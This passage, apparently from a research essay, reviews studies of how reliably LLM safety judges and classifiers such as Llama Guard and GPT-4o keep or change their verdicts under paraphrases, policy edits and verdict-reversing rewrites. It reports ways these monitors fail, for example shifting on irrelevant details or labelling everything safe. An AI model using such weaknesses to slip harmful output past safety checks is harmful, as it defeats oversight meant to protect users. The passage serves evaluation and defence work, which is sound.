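Several recent studies apply parts of this test to safety. Weng and colleagues come closest to testing both stability and sensitivity, though they edit the policy instead of the response. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 515 of the 516 changed verdicts across five judges went from unsafe to safe, as they should. But adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and review notes also changed 2.5 to 10.5 percent of verdicts. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) similarly reports that the judge found more harm when prompts called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when they gave it equivalent titles.

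Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, edited the responses themselves. They paraphrased some and rewrote others so that the correct verdict was reversed. The average accuracy of four judges was:

| Benchmark | After a paraphrase | After a change that reversed the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 71.7% | 63.3% |
| FORTRESS, on national security and public safety | 57.5% | 50.0% |

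The judges did worse when the correct verdict had changed, as in the study of overclaiming, but by a much smaller margin. These figures measure whether the final verdict was right, so they are not S and R. A judge that gave the same wrong verdict on a response and its paraphrase would lose accuracy but keep a perfect S. Each benchmark also had only about 10 to 16 items. In a separate test on 16 transcripts of AI agents, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the violations that the researchers had inserted and judged 15 of 16 corrected transcripts correctly.

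A much larger study covers only edits that should change the verdict. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) used an editing model to remove from unsafe images just the element that violated a written policy, such as a weapon. They checked the results by hand and kept 1,510 pairs. All eight models tested were given the policy, but the best classified only 73 percent of the images correctly. The most common mistake on a pair was to call both images safe. GPT-4o, now an old model, recognized only 39 percent of the unsafe images. A test of stability alone would have missed this problem, because a model that calls every image safe never changes its verdict.

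An average can also hide instability in the cases that matter most. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), paraphrasing changed the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 8B's label on 0.25 percent of the texts it had confidently labeled safe, but on 50 percent of those it had confidently labeled unsafe. The unsafe group may have been very small. But if those rates held on a set with 990 confidently safe texts and 10 confidently unsafe ones, S would be above 0.99 even though half the unsafe labels had changed. A safety team should therefore report S separately for cases initially labeled safe and those initially labeled unsafe.

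Ludwick and Hsiao use an AI agent to write tests for whatever criterion a developer supplies. For toxicity, the agent added a belittling remark without swear words to a neutral text, and the test required that the judge's toxicity score not fall. This test is weaker than R because a judge that gave every text the same score would pass it. Across five criteria, 77 of 133 proposed groups of tests passed automatic checks, and they exposed faults in the judges for all five. No person checked the tests, so some of the apparent faults may be mistakes in the tests.

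None of these studies compares a seed wording with a tuned one, although a comparison with 200 original pairs, 200 edited versions, two wordings and three repeated runs would need only 2,400 judge calls. Most of the effort would go into having people decide which edits make a response more dangerous.
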